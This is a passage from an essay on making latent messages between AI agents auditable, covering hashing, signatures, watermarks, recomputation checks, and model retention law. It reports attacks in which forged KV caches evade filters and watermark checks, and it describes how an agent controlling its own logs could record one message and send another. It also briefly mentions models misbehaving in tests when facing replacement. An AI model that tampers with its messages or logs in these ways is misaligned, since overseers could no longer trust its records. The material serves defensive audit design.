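*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the speed by dividing each message in two. Its agents were trained to state their conclusions in text and send their reasoning as six latent vectors. Averaged over eight sets of questions, they got 57.8% right, compared with 58.4% for agents trained to write everything out. They used 72 tokens per question instead of 505 and took 1.5 seconds instead of 5.5. The models had only about 1 billion weights, and Mou and colleagues haven't established that larger ones would behave the same way.

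A HyLaT log would show the decisions each agent reported to the others, which is more than LatentMAS leaves behind. The reasons would still be in the vectors, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this part "remains opaque". Their training also preserves the model's ability to write out its reasoning, so an investigator could run the archived model on the same input and ask for a full explanation. But that explanation would come from new reasoning in words, and it might not match what the six vectors contained.

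## Proving that a stored state is the one that was sent

An audit is worthless if the archived file isn't the message the planner sent. In a dispute somebody will question whether it is, and the company that kept the file may well be the defendant. Archivists have had the same worry about ordinary computer records. InterPARES, an international project that began in 1999, worked out what it takes to trust one. Its *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) defines an authentic record as one that "is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption". An archivist has to establish the record's identity (who made it, for whom, when, and as part of what business) and demonstrate its integrity, meaning it is complete and unaltered in every essential respect.

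| Property | Question for a latent message | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixity | Are the bits the same as on arrival? | A matching hash |
| Identity | Which agent sent it to which, in which run, and when? | A manifest that nobody can detach or rewrite |
| Integrity | Is everything essential still there and unaltered? | A matching hash, or documented tests if the archive converted the file |
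| Authenticity | Is it the message that the manifest describes? | Identity and integrity together |

Fixity shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that it is labeled correctly. If someone swaps the labels on two of the planner's messages, both files still match their hashes, but each is now evidence about the wrong decision. Authenticity doesn't guarantee that a message's content is true. Duranti (2003), who directed InterPARES, describes it as the trustworthiness of the record "as a record", so an authentic latent message can still contain the planner's mistaken belief that supplier A is cheaper.

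Under the InterPARES rules, a record's bits can change without loss of integrity if everything essential survives, much as a conversion has to preserve only the significant properties. Nobody yet knows which numbers in a KV cache are essential, so an archive has to keep them all unchanged. The rules also come mostly from administrative records, as Duranti and Blanchette point out in *The Authenticity of Electronic Records*, and nobody wrote them for tensors.

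Courts and archivists normally presume that a record is authentic if its creator relied on it in everyday business. A company that bills customers from a ledger, for example, will soon hear about errors in it. An archived latent message lacks this check, because the critic uses the message once, within seconds, and nobody reads the stored copy until something goes wrong. Where the presumption is weak, InterPARES recommends actively verifying the record, for example against copies held elsewhere, a register of messages or an audit trail.

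### Why an altered tensor is hard to notice

A forged KV cache looks like any other cache, so people can't catch it by reading it, as they catch many forged letters by a wrong tone or an impossible date. Brito and Baquero (2026) tested this in *When Latent Agents Lie*, using a system in which several specialists each send a coordinator a short written summary and a full KV cache. A checking agent read the summaries, so it could not tell when an attacker changed a cache and left its summary alone.

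Brito and Baquero then tried filters on the caches themselves. A filter that rejected states of unusual size stopped crude attacks, such as multiplying every number by 8. It failed against an attacker who had the model's weights and searched for harmful states of normal size. Correct answers fell from 21 to 5 on 65 questions that required combining the specialists' evidence, and from 47 to 16 on 100 questions from another test. The filter rejected none of the malicious states in either test. A trained filter did no better than discarding caches at random.

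An archive of latent messages must include the weights, so an insider could mount the same attack on a stored message. The successful defence was a cryptographic manifest, which Brito and Baquero attached to each cache. It ties the sender, session, model, written summary and tensor layout to a hash of the contents. Verification accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones.

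### From a hash to a dated signature

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one bit of a 2 GB cache gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The operator should compute the hash at the handover, from the same memory that the receiver reads, because a hash computed later can't be used to detect changes made in between.

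The hash should cover the manifest as well as the cache, and the manifest's format should mark where each field ends. If the software just joins the fields together, sender "agent1" in run "23" gives the same text as sender "agent12" in run "3", so both have the same hash. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find flaws in eight published cryptographic designs, including a signature hash that gave two readable messages the same result. Missing boundaries between fields were among the recurring causes.

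A hash alone doesn't protect a stored state if a forger can replace both. Brito and Baquero used an HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. This protects a message in transit, but it can't settle a dispute between the two, because either could have produced the HMAC. A digital signature can settle the dispute because the sender signs the hash with a private key that no one else has. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key.

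A signature doesn't prove when someone signed, since the signer can set the clock to any date. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, uses an outside timestamping authority. The operator sends the authority only the hash, so the message stays confidential. The authority adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. This proves that the message existed by then, though not who made it.

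One timestamp can cover a whole day's traffic. For 1,000 messages, the archive hashes each message, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains for the authority to sign. To show later that a message was among the 1,000, the archive needs about ten of the other hashes, or 320 bytes.

### Renewing the evidence

Signature methods weaken as computers and mathematics improve. Once someone can work out an old private key, they can sign a new forgery and backdate it. RFC 4998, a 2007 standard for long-term archives, addresses this by renewing timestamps. Suppose a message has a timestamp from 2026, and in 2029 experts expect its signature method to fail within a few years. The archive gets a new timestamp, with a stronger method, that covers both the message's hash and the old timestamp. In 2036, an investigator can still trust the 2029 timestamp, which shows that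 the 2026 timestamp existed by 2029. Nobody could forge the 2026 timestamp at that point, so the message must have existed in 2026. If the archive renews only after the old method has failed, this no longer proves the date, because the old timestamp could have been forged before the renewal.

Replacing a weakening hash function takes more work, because the archive has to read every stored message again and hash it with the new function. An operator that stores 3.3 terabytes a day has about 1.2 petabytes after a year. At the speed Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, one machine would take about six weeks to hash all of it. If the archive kept only a message's hash, it has to recompute the message before it can hash it again.

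Weak hashes are particularly dangerous when the depositor may be dishonest. The first practical attacks on a hash function usually let an attacker prepare two files with the same hash, as researchers did for the older SHA-1 in 2017. A company could archive a harmless version of a cache and later swap in another with the same hash. These attacks involve hiding meaningless bits in the files, which is easier in a cache than in a letter because a cache has about a billion numbers whose last digits hardly matter.

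### Which algorithms to trust at the end of 2026

Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could forge either kind. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, published two replacements. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a US executive order from June requires the most important government systems to use post-quantum signatures by 2031.

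AI has made the schedule less certain. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. For the smallest test version, recovering a key takes under four hours on one server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew HAWK. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind made it cheaper to forge signatures with old 1,024-bit RSA keys, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, as Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) notes.

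The most recent findings are still secret. On 2 December the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". NIST's statement the next day named no algorithms, which Soghoian (2026) complains about in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the findings on 5 December and said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. On 15 March 2027, the Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key in website certificates.

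Anthropic also published research on lattices on 30 November. The research has no practical consequences for today's systems, but the company said that it lowers "long-term confidence in structured lattices", the kind that ML-DSA uses. Long-term security matters more for an archive than for a website. An archive could sign with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. The smallest SLH-DSA signatures are about 8 kilobytes, which is negligible compared with the size of a cache. None of the published attacks affects SHA-256. Archives with elliptic-curve timestamps would still be wise to renew them now instead of waiting for 2031.

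### Signing the weights

The model's weights need the same protection, because anyone who can alter the archived critic can change what a replay shows. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. If the developer signs and timestamps the weights when the model goes into service, an investigator can later check whether the archived copy matches the released version.

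The signature doesn't prove that the operator ran that version on the day of the accident. Proving that requires the message's manifest to include the hash of the weights in use, and the investigator to test whether those weights produce the stored state.

### A watermark inside the cache

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, put the proof of origin into the cache itself:

1. A secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value vector, with a different selection for each layer.
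2. The sender adds a small amount to some of these numbers and subtracts it from others, in a pattern that also depends on the key.
3. The checker regenerates the pattern and flips the sign wherever the sender subtracted. The small amounts now all point the same way, while the cache's natural values tend to cancel out.
4. The checker scores how strongly the pattern shows. The handover passes if the score is above 0.01.

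In 1,500 handovers between LatentMAS agents, the right key always scored at least 0.291 and wrong keys at most 0.007. Accuracy on school arithmetic stayed at about 92%. A version that ties the key to the question blocked 499 of an attacker's 500 attempts to reuse an old cache.

The results on tampering are much less convincing than the paper's claim of 100% detection suggests. The checker still detected the watermark after each attack, so the altered caches pass under the paper's own rule. One attack on the value vectors reduced the system's accuracy from 92.4% to zero, while the average score fell only from 0.307 to 0.291. Another reduced accuracy to 1.4% with a score of 0.302, which is well within the normal variation of unaltered caches, so a stricter pass mark wouldn't catch it. Beheshti and Xu could identify which layers an attacker had changed by comparing 500 altered caches with the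 originals, but an investigator with one suspect file has no original to compare it with.

KVMARK may be more useful for tracing where a cache came from. Its watermark survived rounding to 8 bits, after which a hash of the original cache no longer matches. When an agent discarded the cache it received and made up its own, the earlier agent's watermark was almost always missing, so the substitution could be detected. But the operator holds the master key and could also watermark a fabricated cache. Anyone who recomputes a watermarked cache needs the key too, because the result won't match the stored hash until they add the same watermark.

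### Recomputing the state as a test

A signature shows that nobody has changed a message since it was signed, but not that the planner's model produced it. To check that, an investigator can run the archived planner on the archived inputs and compare the result with the stored state. The run requires matching hardware or an emulator that reproduces every rounding.

The single hash that Cankaya proposes keeping is enough for the comparison, without the rest of the cache, if it is a hash of the last layer's state at the last position. Attention at that position draws on the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer, so a change to the prompt, the weights or the software will almost certainly alter the final state. A 32-byte hash can therefore check a computation that produced a 2 GB cache. The check isn't a strict guarantee, because rounding could conceivably erase a very small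 change before it reaches the final state.

This works well for KV caches and for latent steps, where each output becomes the next input, but less well for a system like Interlat, which sends the last-layer state for every token. The model doesn't use the earlier states to compute the final one, so someone could alter a stored earlier state without affecting the hash. For such a system, the operator should hash the entire message.

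If the archive also saved the input vector of each latent step, a forger could have replaced those vectors. The investigator should therefore check that applying the correction matrix to each step's output gives the saved input of the next step.

Recomputation can expose a record that was false when the operator signed it. Suppose the planner's instructions told it to favour supplier A, and the company later archives a version without that sentence. The real cache won't match one recomputed from the edited prompt. To avoid detection, the company would have to run the planner on the edited prompt and archive those results instead, so that the prompt and cache matched. An outside timestamp from the day of the run makes this much harder, because the company would have had to prepare the fake before it knew there was anything to hide.

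### How many records to check

Nobody would recompute every message a busy service sends. An auditor can pick some at random, and if a fraction *p* of all records is false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 1% of the records are false, each check has a 99% chance of missing. For 300 checks,

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%

With 100 checks the chance is about 63%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work as well for ten million messages as for a hundred thousand. Emulating a 70-billion-weight model on one server processor would take nine minutes per replay, by a rough estimate, so 300 checks would take about 45 hours.

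The rarer false records are, the more checks it takes to find one. If only 0.1% of records are false, 300 random checks have about a 26% chance of finding one, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. If an operator falsified one record out of a million, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Random sampling can show that most of an operator's records are genuine, but after an accident the investigator has to check the record of the run involved.

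The operator must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, for example by timestamping their hashes. The formula also assumes that every false record fails the check, but a consistent fake passes it.

### Checks that tolerate rounding

If the investigator can't reproduce every bit, the hashes won't match even for a genuine record. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced two checks that allow for rounding. In the first, the verifier reruns the model on the recorded text with the original random seed and measures how far each recorded token is from the one the rerun would have chosen. More than 98% of tokens normally match exactly. With 300 tokens, the check almost perfectly distinguished a model secretly rounded to 4 bits from the real one. Latent steps have no tokens, so this check can't cover them.

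The other check compares hidden states. The operator multiplies each state *a* by a random matrix *P*, which shrinks it from thousands of numbers to a handful, and stores the result as a fingerprint. The verifier recomputes the state as *â*, shrinks it with the same matrix, and measures the distance

‖*P* *a* − *P* *â*‖

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so comparing two short fingerprints shows whether the long vectors behind them are close. Fingerprints from only two tokens were enough to recognise the 4-bit model. At eight two-byte numbers per state, fingerprints for 80 latent steps would take up 1,280 bytes.

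Karvonen and colleagues decided how much distance to allow by running honest copies on different accelerators and measuring how far apart they were. They used ordinary text, so an archive would need to set a separate limit for latent steps, where errors can build up, or restart each step from its saved input. Any tolerance also leaves room for forgery. Cankaya warns that a dishonest operator could hide information in differences that an approximate check has to accept, and a small change might reverse a close decision.

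### What a match leaves open

A match, exact or approximate, shows that this model would produce this state from this input. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability" and point out that a provider could write any text, run the model over it, and store valid fingerprints.

A match also doesn't show that the state reached the critic. To record that, the critic's software could sign a receipt containing the hash of the cache it loaded. If the two agents belong to different companies, each company then has evidence that the other can't forge. LatentMAS allows a further check because the critic's outgoing cache begins with the planner's positions. Those positions should be identical to the planner's stored message, and the critic's later positions should match a replay that starts from them. Even if the critic received the message, it may not have affected the choice. Only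 an experiment with swapped messages can settle whether it did.

The problem is harder when a system controls its own logging. If an agent can write to the log and use the signing key, it can record a harmless message, send a different one, and sign the record, and every hash and timestamp will still be valid. Brito and Baquero explicitly exclude this case from their manifest's protection. KVMARK doesn't solve it either, because a compromised agent that reads its inputs can mark a malicious cache with its own valid key.

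The hashing and signing therefore have to happen somewhere the agents can't reach. Cankaya mentions growing interest in network taps, devices that record a server's traffic without relying on the server's software. A tap could hash caches that travel between machines, but it would miss a handover between two agents on the same machine.

### Converting a record without losing the proof

A careful conversion fails a hash check just as a forgery does. If an archive rounds a cache to 8 bits or translates it for a newer model, the result no longer matches the hash that the sender signed in 2026. The new version would still be authentic under InterPARES's criteria if everything essential survived, but the signed hash can verify only the original bits.

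If an archive has widened bfloat16 numbers to 32 bits, an investigator can reverse the conversion and check the result against the original hash. Rounding and translation can't be reversed, so the archive has to document what it did. InterPARES asks for the date, the person responsible, the relation between the original and the copy, and the effect of the change. For a latent message, the archive should also record, in the same entry, the hashes before and after, the conversion program and its settings, and the results of replaying both versions. It then signs and timestamps the entry.

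A chain of such entries shows who changed the record and when, but an outsider can check that the conversion was honest only by running the program again on the original. If the archive has deleted the original, a court has to trust the archive's account of every step. The 2 GB original is therefore worth keeping even when no current system can use it, and the converted copy can be used for everyday work.

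## Who keeps the models and records, and for how long

Someone can replay a latent message in 2036 only if an organisation has spent ten years keeping the files, paying for storage and testing the copies. In a 2023 talk, the Digital Preservation Coalition (DPC), an association of archives, libraries and similar institutions, defined digital preservation as a series of "managed activities" that keep material accessible for as long as necessary, so a hard drive that nobody checks doesn't qualify. The speaker also called "trusted repository", a standard term for a reliable digital archive, a misnomer, because users trust the people who run the archive and their procedures. For a closed model, those people usually work for the developer.

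### What developers have promised

Anthropic made the clearest promise in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each retired model and interview the model about its development and use. Anthropic gave four reasons, none of which was preserving evidence for accident investigations: some users value old models, researchers want to study them, some models misbehaved in tests when faced with replacement, and models might have interests of their own.

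Anthropic changed the promise slightly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its description of how its models should think and behave. It said it would try to preserve the weights even if the company closes, and it added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had developed with its customers' photos.

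Anthropic's promise to keep model weights doesn't mention the runtime, so the company could fulfill it and still lose the software versions and batch sizes that an exact replay needs. It is also unclear whether a link between two agents would count as a model, or whether the company keeps the rounded version of a model that it served.

Outsiders have no general right to use the preserved weights. In *Model deprecations*, a notice to developers, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model, and hopes to make past models public again at some point. It has done this for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers and to developers who apply, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic didn't commit to doing the same for other models. Even with Opus 3, a subscriber can send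 text and read the answer, but can't load a KV cache from an old run.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's promise went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, CEO Sam Altman posted that the company would keep the weights on a "special hard drive" for future historians, LatestLY reported. Altman didn't say how long OpenAI would keep them, and his post covered only one model, so an investigator could hardly rely on it.

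Customers who adapt a closed model have even less control over whether it is preserved. OpenAI scheduled 17 model identifiers for shutdown on 23 October 2026, including versions that customers had fine-tuned, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). OpenAI may keep the weights after it ends access, but it hosts these versions itself, so customers whose agents ran on them can't keep their own copies.

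### Public weights without an archive

If a developer publishes a model's weights, preserving the model no longer depends on one company. Campaigners want OpenAI to do this with GPT-4o, which it removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) covered the campaign in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI hadn't replied by 11 October.

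Another campaigner proposed in October that OpenAI release only the finished weights, without training data, training methods or internal tools. That would be easier for OpenAI to accept, but an investigator would need some of the internal tools, such as the software that served the model. Public demand is also lower for an archive than for a working product. A petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures, while one to release its weights for research had 472.

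During the same campaign, in September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model answered when a conversation turned emotional or sensitive. OpenAI described this as a safety measure. A log that recorded only the user's selection would lead an investigator to the wrong weights for those replies, however well OpenAI had preserved the models.

Models that are already public often have many copies but no formal archive. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 models that interpret satellite images and other data about the Earth. Most had public code, but almost none had what the reviewers consider archival permanence. That would normally mean depositing a fixed version with an institution that gives it a permanent identifier, whereas the owner of an ordinary code repository can overwrite or delete it at any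 time. In a survey, eleven scientists who might use these models rated the importance of open-source availability at 6.3 out of 7, above that of benchmark scores.

The lack of a formal archive may not matter much for a popular language model. If the message's manifest includes a hash of the weights, an investigator can accept a copy from anyone and check that it is the right one. An operator's fine-tuned version or a link trained for one pair of agents is more likely to disappear, because nobody else has a reason to download it.

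### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on records, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that chooses between suppliers A and B would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. In the text adopted in 2024, the companies that supply and use such systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). Suppliers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18). The required documents describe the system and how its developers tested it, but don't include the weights. In 2036, an investigator might therefore have a legal right to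 a description of the planner after the companies had lawfully deleted both the planner and its messages.

Even these duties aren't in force yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but Parliament approved a postponement in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval at the end of that month. Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems like the hiring and credit examples. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the law's main provisions as unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes much the same point as a criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), where she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only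 gained time.

Financial firms have older and stricter duties. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep business communications, including internal ones, for at least three years, and some other records for six. Since a 2022 amendment, a broker's electronic archive must be able to produce each record in both a human-readable form and a usable electronic format. A 2017 EU regulation requires investment firms to keep records that let the regulator reconstruct each key stage of a transaction. Firms must usually keep these records for five years, which a regulator can extend to seven.

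Liability law may give companies a stronger reason to keep records than the AI Act does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, is due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a product will generally have ten years from its sale to bring a claim. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and to present it in a way that is easy to understand. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a company only has to disclose evidence it still has, so it might be safer deleting a latent message early, while that is still legal, than keeping it and having to explain it.

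### Whether an unreadable tensor counts as a log

An operator could argue that storing the tensors satisfies Article 12. The system records them automatically, they capture exactly what one agent sent another, and the article doesn't require logs to be in words. Ordinary computer logs also need software to read them.

The purpose of the article counts against this, because the logs are supposed to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. A billion numbers that nobody can interpret don't help with any of these. Article 13 also requires the supplier's instructions to explain, where relevant, how users can collect, store and interpret the logs. Nobody could yet write an adequate explanation for a KV cache.

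A tensor alone would probably not satisfy Article 12, but an operator may not need to log the tensor. A log line such as "14:03:07, planner sent 6,290 positions to critic" is a readable record of an event. That line, together with the agents' text inputs, tool calls and final answers, might well satisfy the article, even though they omit the content of the planner's message. A regulator could respond that people can't identify a risk without that content. The article is general enough to support either reading, and no court has had to choose because the rule isn't yet in force.

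The financial rules leave less room for the operator's argument. A regulator can't usefully read a printout of a cache or reconstruct a key stage of a trade from it. It is harder to say whether the rules cover latent messages at all. An email from a broker's research desk to its trading desk is clearly an internal communication. If two AI agents do the same jobs and one sends the other a cache, the firm could call it a communication or an intermediate result inside a single computer program. The second label would be convenient for the firm, but the cache would serve the same purpose as the email.

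A broker could make the record readable by attaching a verbalizer's description. But verbalizers often get details wrong, so the broker's official records would contain many false statements.

### What guidance on agents asks for

Recent guidance goes further than the law on what to record. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets out research priorities in AI safety, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. A companion report on managing the risks of agents lists ten principles, and the third is auditability. It asks that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. The work is divided as follows:

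- Developers build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved documents influenced it.
- The organisations that deploy agents protect those logs against tampering.
- Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent, even across company boundaries.

A text log from LatentMAS can't meet the request for reasoning traces, because the planner weighs and rejects options in latent steps. Its operator would have to store the states and hope someone can read them, or make the planner write out its reasoning, which would use up most of the time that latent messages save. Bengio and colleagues quote a more lenient version of the request from Google, whose approach to agent security calls for recording intermediate reasoning steps only where feasible. The principle doesn't include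 a retention period or call for keeping the model.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower view of what auditors need. In its example, an office agent reads customer records and then emails someone information it should have kept private. An auditor has to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper says the unit of record should be an action that some policy covers, such as a database query, an approval or a handover to another agent, and "not every latent model state".

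Leaving the states inside a single agent out of the log is sensible, since few policies refer to them. But a latent message is also a handover, which is on the list of actions to record. Nian and colleagues add that a policy is undecidable if the log lacks a field the policy depends on, meaning that an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied, no matter how many other events are logged. Suppose a company forbids its agents to pass customers' bank details to the purchasing agent. The auditor can search text messages for account numbers, but for latent messages the log shows only that a handover took place, so the auditor can't tell whether any handover by an agent that had seen bank details broke the rule. By Nian and colleagues' own standard, then, auditors would need the content of some latent messages.

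Their evidence suggests that checking and logging ordinary actions is practical. Checking each action before it runs and adding it to a tamper-evident log took a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Hashing a full 2.06 GB cache would take over six seconds at the speed Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, although hashing it in parallel would cut that considerably.

Few systems meet even the basic requirements today. Nian and colleagues counted 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, and only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against undetected changes. Operators who don't yet protect their text logs seem unlikely to do better with tensors soon.

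### The cost of keeping old models usable

Storing weights is cheap. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, which costs $2.80 a month, or $336 over ten years, at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Anthropic calls its promise to keep weights a low-cost first step. Serving models to the public is more expensive, and the company reports that this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

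An archive needs to start each model occasionally and check that it still works. A commenter on Mowshowitz's LessWrong forum post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggested that Anthropic restart its old models from time to time. The commenter thought the computing for a monthly run would be negligible, but the work of reinstalling the software a model depends on might not be. That matches what archivists have found with emulators. If a developer keeps 100 versions and an engineer needs two days a year to restore and test each one, the tests take 200 working days a year, which is nearly a full-time job. Renting four accelerators for a day would add a few hundred dollars per model, as long as somebody still rents out the right kind.

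Latent messages can cost far more to store than models. A service that produces 3.3 terabytes of them a day would accumulate about 12 petabytes in ten years, and storing them would then cost around $240,000 a month. Few companies would pay that to keep material that almost nobody will look at.

### Privacy, secrecy and theft

Even if storage were free, archives would have good reasons to delete latent messages. Someone with the model's weights can often recover a user's exact words from stored hidden states, so these archives can expose private conversations. EU data-protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary and lets people ask for their data to be erased, with exceptions such as for legal claims.

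Erasing one person's data is fairly simple in a text log but very difficult in latent messages. In a chain like LatentMAS, every later agent's message repeats the same data. The archive may also hold converted copies, verbalizer descriptions, and pairs of texts and states for training new tools. An archivist can't remove a name just by deleting the cache entries for its tokens, because the entries for later positions already include information from them.

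Research offers little help so far. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that retain information between tasks, and found more on accumulating and retrieving that information than on governing or deleting it. It also describes incomplete deletion, where a record is gone but something derived from it survives. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how operators collect, keep and redact evidence. Under that approach, it might be impossible to tell whether a policy was followed because the operator rightly refused to keep the data.

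Developers also regard closed weights as trade secrets. The DPC speaker noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture and hardware, and doubted that requests from archivists would have much success. One of the GPT-4o campaigners complained that OpenAI considers the model outdated and is retiring it, yet also considers it too valuable ever to release. These positions are compatible, since competitors can still learn from a retired model how its successors work.

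Old weights are a security risk too, because a thief could run them without the live service's monitoring. This risk probably shrinks with age. Bengio and colleagues put public models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks. If that gap persists, a stolen five-year-old general model will usually give thieves little ability they couldn't get from a free download. The coalition behind GPT-4o argues similarly that OpenAI's own 2024 assessment rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But an old model may also have memorised personal data from its training, and the risk of exposing that data doesn't shrink at the same rate.

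### Keeping less

Operators can avoid most of these costs by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. Random sampling is the simplest way to keep less, but an operator that keeps 1% of its messages has a 99% chance of having deleted the one it needs to investigate an accident.

Another option is to keep everything for a short time and save the relevant part when something goes wrong. If it kept records for six months, the AI Act's minimum for logs, the same busy service would hold about 600 terabytes at a time, for around $12,000 a month. Similarly, the Act requires a supplier, after a serious incident, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes (Article 73).

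This fails if the harm is discovered after the window closes. Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory during an ordinary session and that it may take effect much later. By then, the operator could have deleted the message that planted it. The operator also shouldn't be the only one who can declare an incident, because its lawyers might prefer to wait until the window has closed. A customer's complaint or a regulator's request should be enough to stop the deletion.

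For messages outside the window, an operator can keep the hash, the manifest, and the token IDs and input vectors needed to recompute the tensors. These take up about 1.4 MB per message, so a thousand messages a day for ten years would need roughly 5 terabytes and cost about $100 a month to store. This saves money but doesn't improve privacy, because the token IDs encode the user's words.

A regulator could also require a short text summary of every latent message, like the conclusions that HyLaT's agents already write. This would partly establish a duty to keep readable records. But a summary is reliable only if the agent that wrote it is, and in Brito and Baquero's attacks the summaries stayed the same while the caches changed. Any such rule should therefore require operators to keep the tensors as well, at least for the six months.

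### Giving a copy to someone else

The company holding the evidence may be the one under investigation. None of these schedules addresses that problem, but an outside custodian could solve it. Software buyers have used escrow for decades. The vendor deposits its source code with a neutral firm, which releases it to the buyer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. An AI developer could deposit weights and a working runtime on similar terms, and the custodian would release them to a court-appointed expert after an accident. Escrow would also preserve the models if the developer closes, which Anthropic has so far promised only to try to do.

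Developers will worry that the deposit could be stolen from the custodian. A developer can encrypt the deposit and split the key, so that the custodian can't open it without a second key holder, such as a court. The developer shouldn't be that second holder, because it could then block an investigation into itself.

The custodian has to test the deposit before it is sealed. An escrow firm that accepts a 140 GB file without running it may discover ten years later that the tokenizer is missing. The custodian should run the stored test prompt on its own machines and compare the hidden states with the developer's. It should repeat this every year or two, which means opening the deposit under supervision each time. The DPC speaker doubted that archives could take in AI systems, except perhaps small, self-contained ones with precise and stable requirements for reproducing them. The speaker was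 thinking of services that change constantly, like web search. A retired model no longer changes, and a preservation objective can supply the precise requirements, so the main remaining problem is its size.

A developer that refuses to release its weights could let investigators use them on its premises. OpenAI began something similar for current models in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The programme also has procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest. An accident investigator could replay old messages in the same way without removing any trade secrets. But the developer would control the machines and could supply the wrong weights, so the investigator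 would still need a hash of the weights that an outsider had timestamped when the model was in service.
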